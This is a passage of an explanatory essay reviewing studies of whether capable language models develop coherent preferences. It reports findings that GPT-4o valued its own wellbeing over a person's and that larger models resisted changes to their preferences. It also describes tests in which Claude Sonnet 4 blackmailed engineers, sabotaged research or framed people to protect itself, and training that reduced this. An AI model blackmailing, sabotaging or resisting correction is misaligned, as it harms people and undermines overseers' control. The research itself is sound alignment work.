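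### Do more capable models have more consistent preferences?

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected capable AI systems to have consistent preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 23 language models, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10%, or an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each question, the model had to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers asked most questions ten times, with the outcomes in both orders, to estimate how often the model prefers one to the other.

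They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Their model gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and variance σ², so that

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. If utilities that fit some of the answers also predict the rest, the answers come close to a single ranking.

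As models became more capable, the predictions improved and cycles became rarer. In the largest models, three outcomes formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, whereas random choices between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The value that models put on a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its prizes. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

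These results support the prediction that preferences become more consistent as capability grows, at least for models released up to early 2025. They don't show that avoiding waste is the cause, since nobody had been putting the models through cycles of losing trades. A consistent ranking also doesn't have to be a goal. A program that scored each description by counting its pleasant words would never produce a cycle, because any single score gives a transitive ranking.

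The forced-choice questions are a further problem, because a model that can't compare the Fabergé egg with the wedding album must still answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues treat growing decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap directly. On close comparisons, GPT-4o often answered "A" in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often answered "B". Averaging over the two orders turns this into an even split, which the researchers interpret as indifference. They show that averaging makes the utilities fit much better, but a model with a preferential gap might give the same answers. Telling the two apart would require improving one outcome slightly, such as by adding a dollar to the egg, and checking whether the even split disappears.

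Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six languages, added typing errors, changed the labels and put the questions inside long software logs. The preference rankings hardly changed in either of the two models they tested. The rankings are therefore not accidents of wording, but they describe a model's stated preferences, which may differ from what it would do.

### Which values the models had

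The preferences of these models were consistent enough to have disturbing implications. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers calculated these exchange rates from curves fitted to many separate comparisons, and the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

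Larger models were also more averse to future changes in their own preferences. On the other hand, they were more averse to gaining power by coercion. If coherence improved goals in general, we would expect the more coherent models to do better on the whole list, but they did better on only part of it.

The models' utilities also became more alike as capability increased, which better fits the claim that consistency pushes every system towards the same goals. But Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the cause is training data. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models could converge even if consistency had no effect on their values. Testing this would require training equally capable models on different values and seeing whether they still converge.

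One of their experiments addresses this to a limited extent. They retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. Another language model played the assembly's members, using profiles from US census data. On new questions, the small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It still chose its highest-utility option in 30.0% of open-ended questions, down from 36.6%.

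The retraining needs only a table of questions and target probabilities, which could describe the preferences of an assembly or of a saboteur. The model didn't keep drifting back to its old values or become wildly inconsistent under the new ones. Either result would have suggested that only some goals are compatible with coherence. However, this was one small model with one fairly benign target.

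### Consistent preferences and repeatable behaviour

Averaging a model's answers hides how much they vary from one attempt to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured that variation, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define a model's *error-incoherence* as the share of its error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, while one that answers 3 half the time and −3 half the time has the same error, all from variance. If a model answers 1 and 5 equally often, its average answer is 3, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4, and its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 31%.

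Error-incoherence is a different property from having inconsistent preferences. Before any repair, the factory system's preferences formed a cycle, but it would have given the same answers every day. A system that picks its preferred plan only 70% of the time may still have preferences that form a transitive ranking on average. Error-incoherence also depends on someone else's idea of the right answer. By the careful operator's standard, a saboteur that sabotages every time has an error-incoherence of zero.

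The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questionnaires about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. On every task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer, but the same pattern appeared among attempts at a single question. Longer-than-average attempts were less consistent with one another than shorter ones, but about as accurate.

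Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of questions. As models grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with considerable noise. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that minimises a simple mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

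Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That is evidence against a strong form of coherence pressure, in which capability by itself makes behaviour consistent. But variance can make up a rising share of a model's error even as its behaviour becomes less erratic. If the squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and the variance from 3 to 1, the model has become more accurate and more consistent, but variance's share of the error has risen from 25% to 50%.

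The tasks also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models had been trained to give roughly those answers. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They expect greater capability to shrink the first gap, along with the variance. If developers reward the wrong thing, the second gap would then account for most of the remaining error.

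Hägele and colleagues also made o4-mini more consistent without retraining it, by averaging the probabilities it gave over several attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same, as the mathematics predicts. In the example with answers of 1 and 5, averaging four attempts lowers the variance from 4 to 1 but leaves the average answer at 3, which is still wrong.

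### Training that changed behaviour

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways of giving a model better values. Their tests put a model in fictional situations where it could protect itself or advance its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something of this kind in 22% of cases. The table shows how often it did so after further training on different kinds of conversation. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

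| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because its conversations differ so much from the tests. In the conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, while in the tests the model itself must act. Training on these conversations also had the best overall effect on a broader automated assessment of the model's conduct. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests was less reliable in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often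 than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

The content of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing it, Claude compared each reply with the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act, and rewrote the reply to fit. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no further training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for reward.

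Coherence may well have helped here. A model that learns why blackmail is wrong by giving advice, and then refrains from blackmail itself, applies one value to two very different situations, much as in Ngo's value systematisation. But the value came from the constitution. A fairer test of whether coherence constrains goals would repeat the training with a constitution that put finishing the task above everything else. If the good values spread to new situations and the ruthless ones didn't, that would be evidence that coherence constrains goals. If both spread equally well, coherence would be extending whatever values the training supplied. The experiments all trained models to behave well, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

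Kutasov and colleagues tested mainly small and medium-sized models, can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss, and don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

They also found an inconsistency that training had not removed. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the fictional situation had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model then falls back on what it learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. The AI's name makes no moral difference to blackmail, so pressure to be consistent would give the model a reason to treat all names alike. It could do that by refusing to blackmail under any name, or by being equally willing under all of them.
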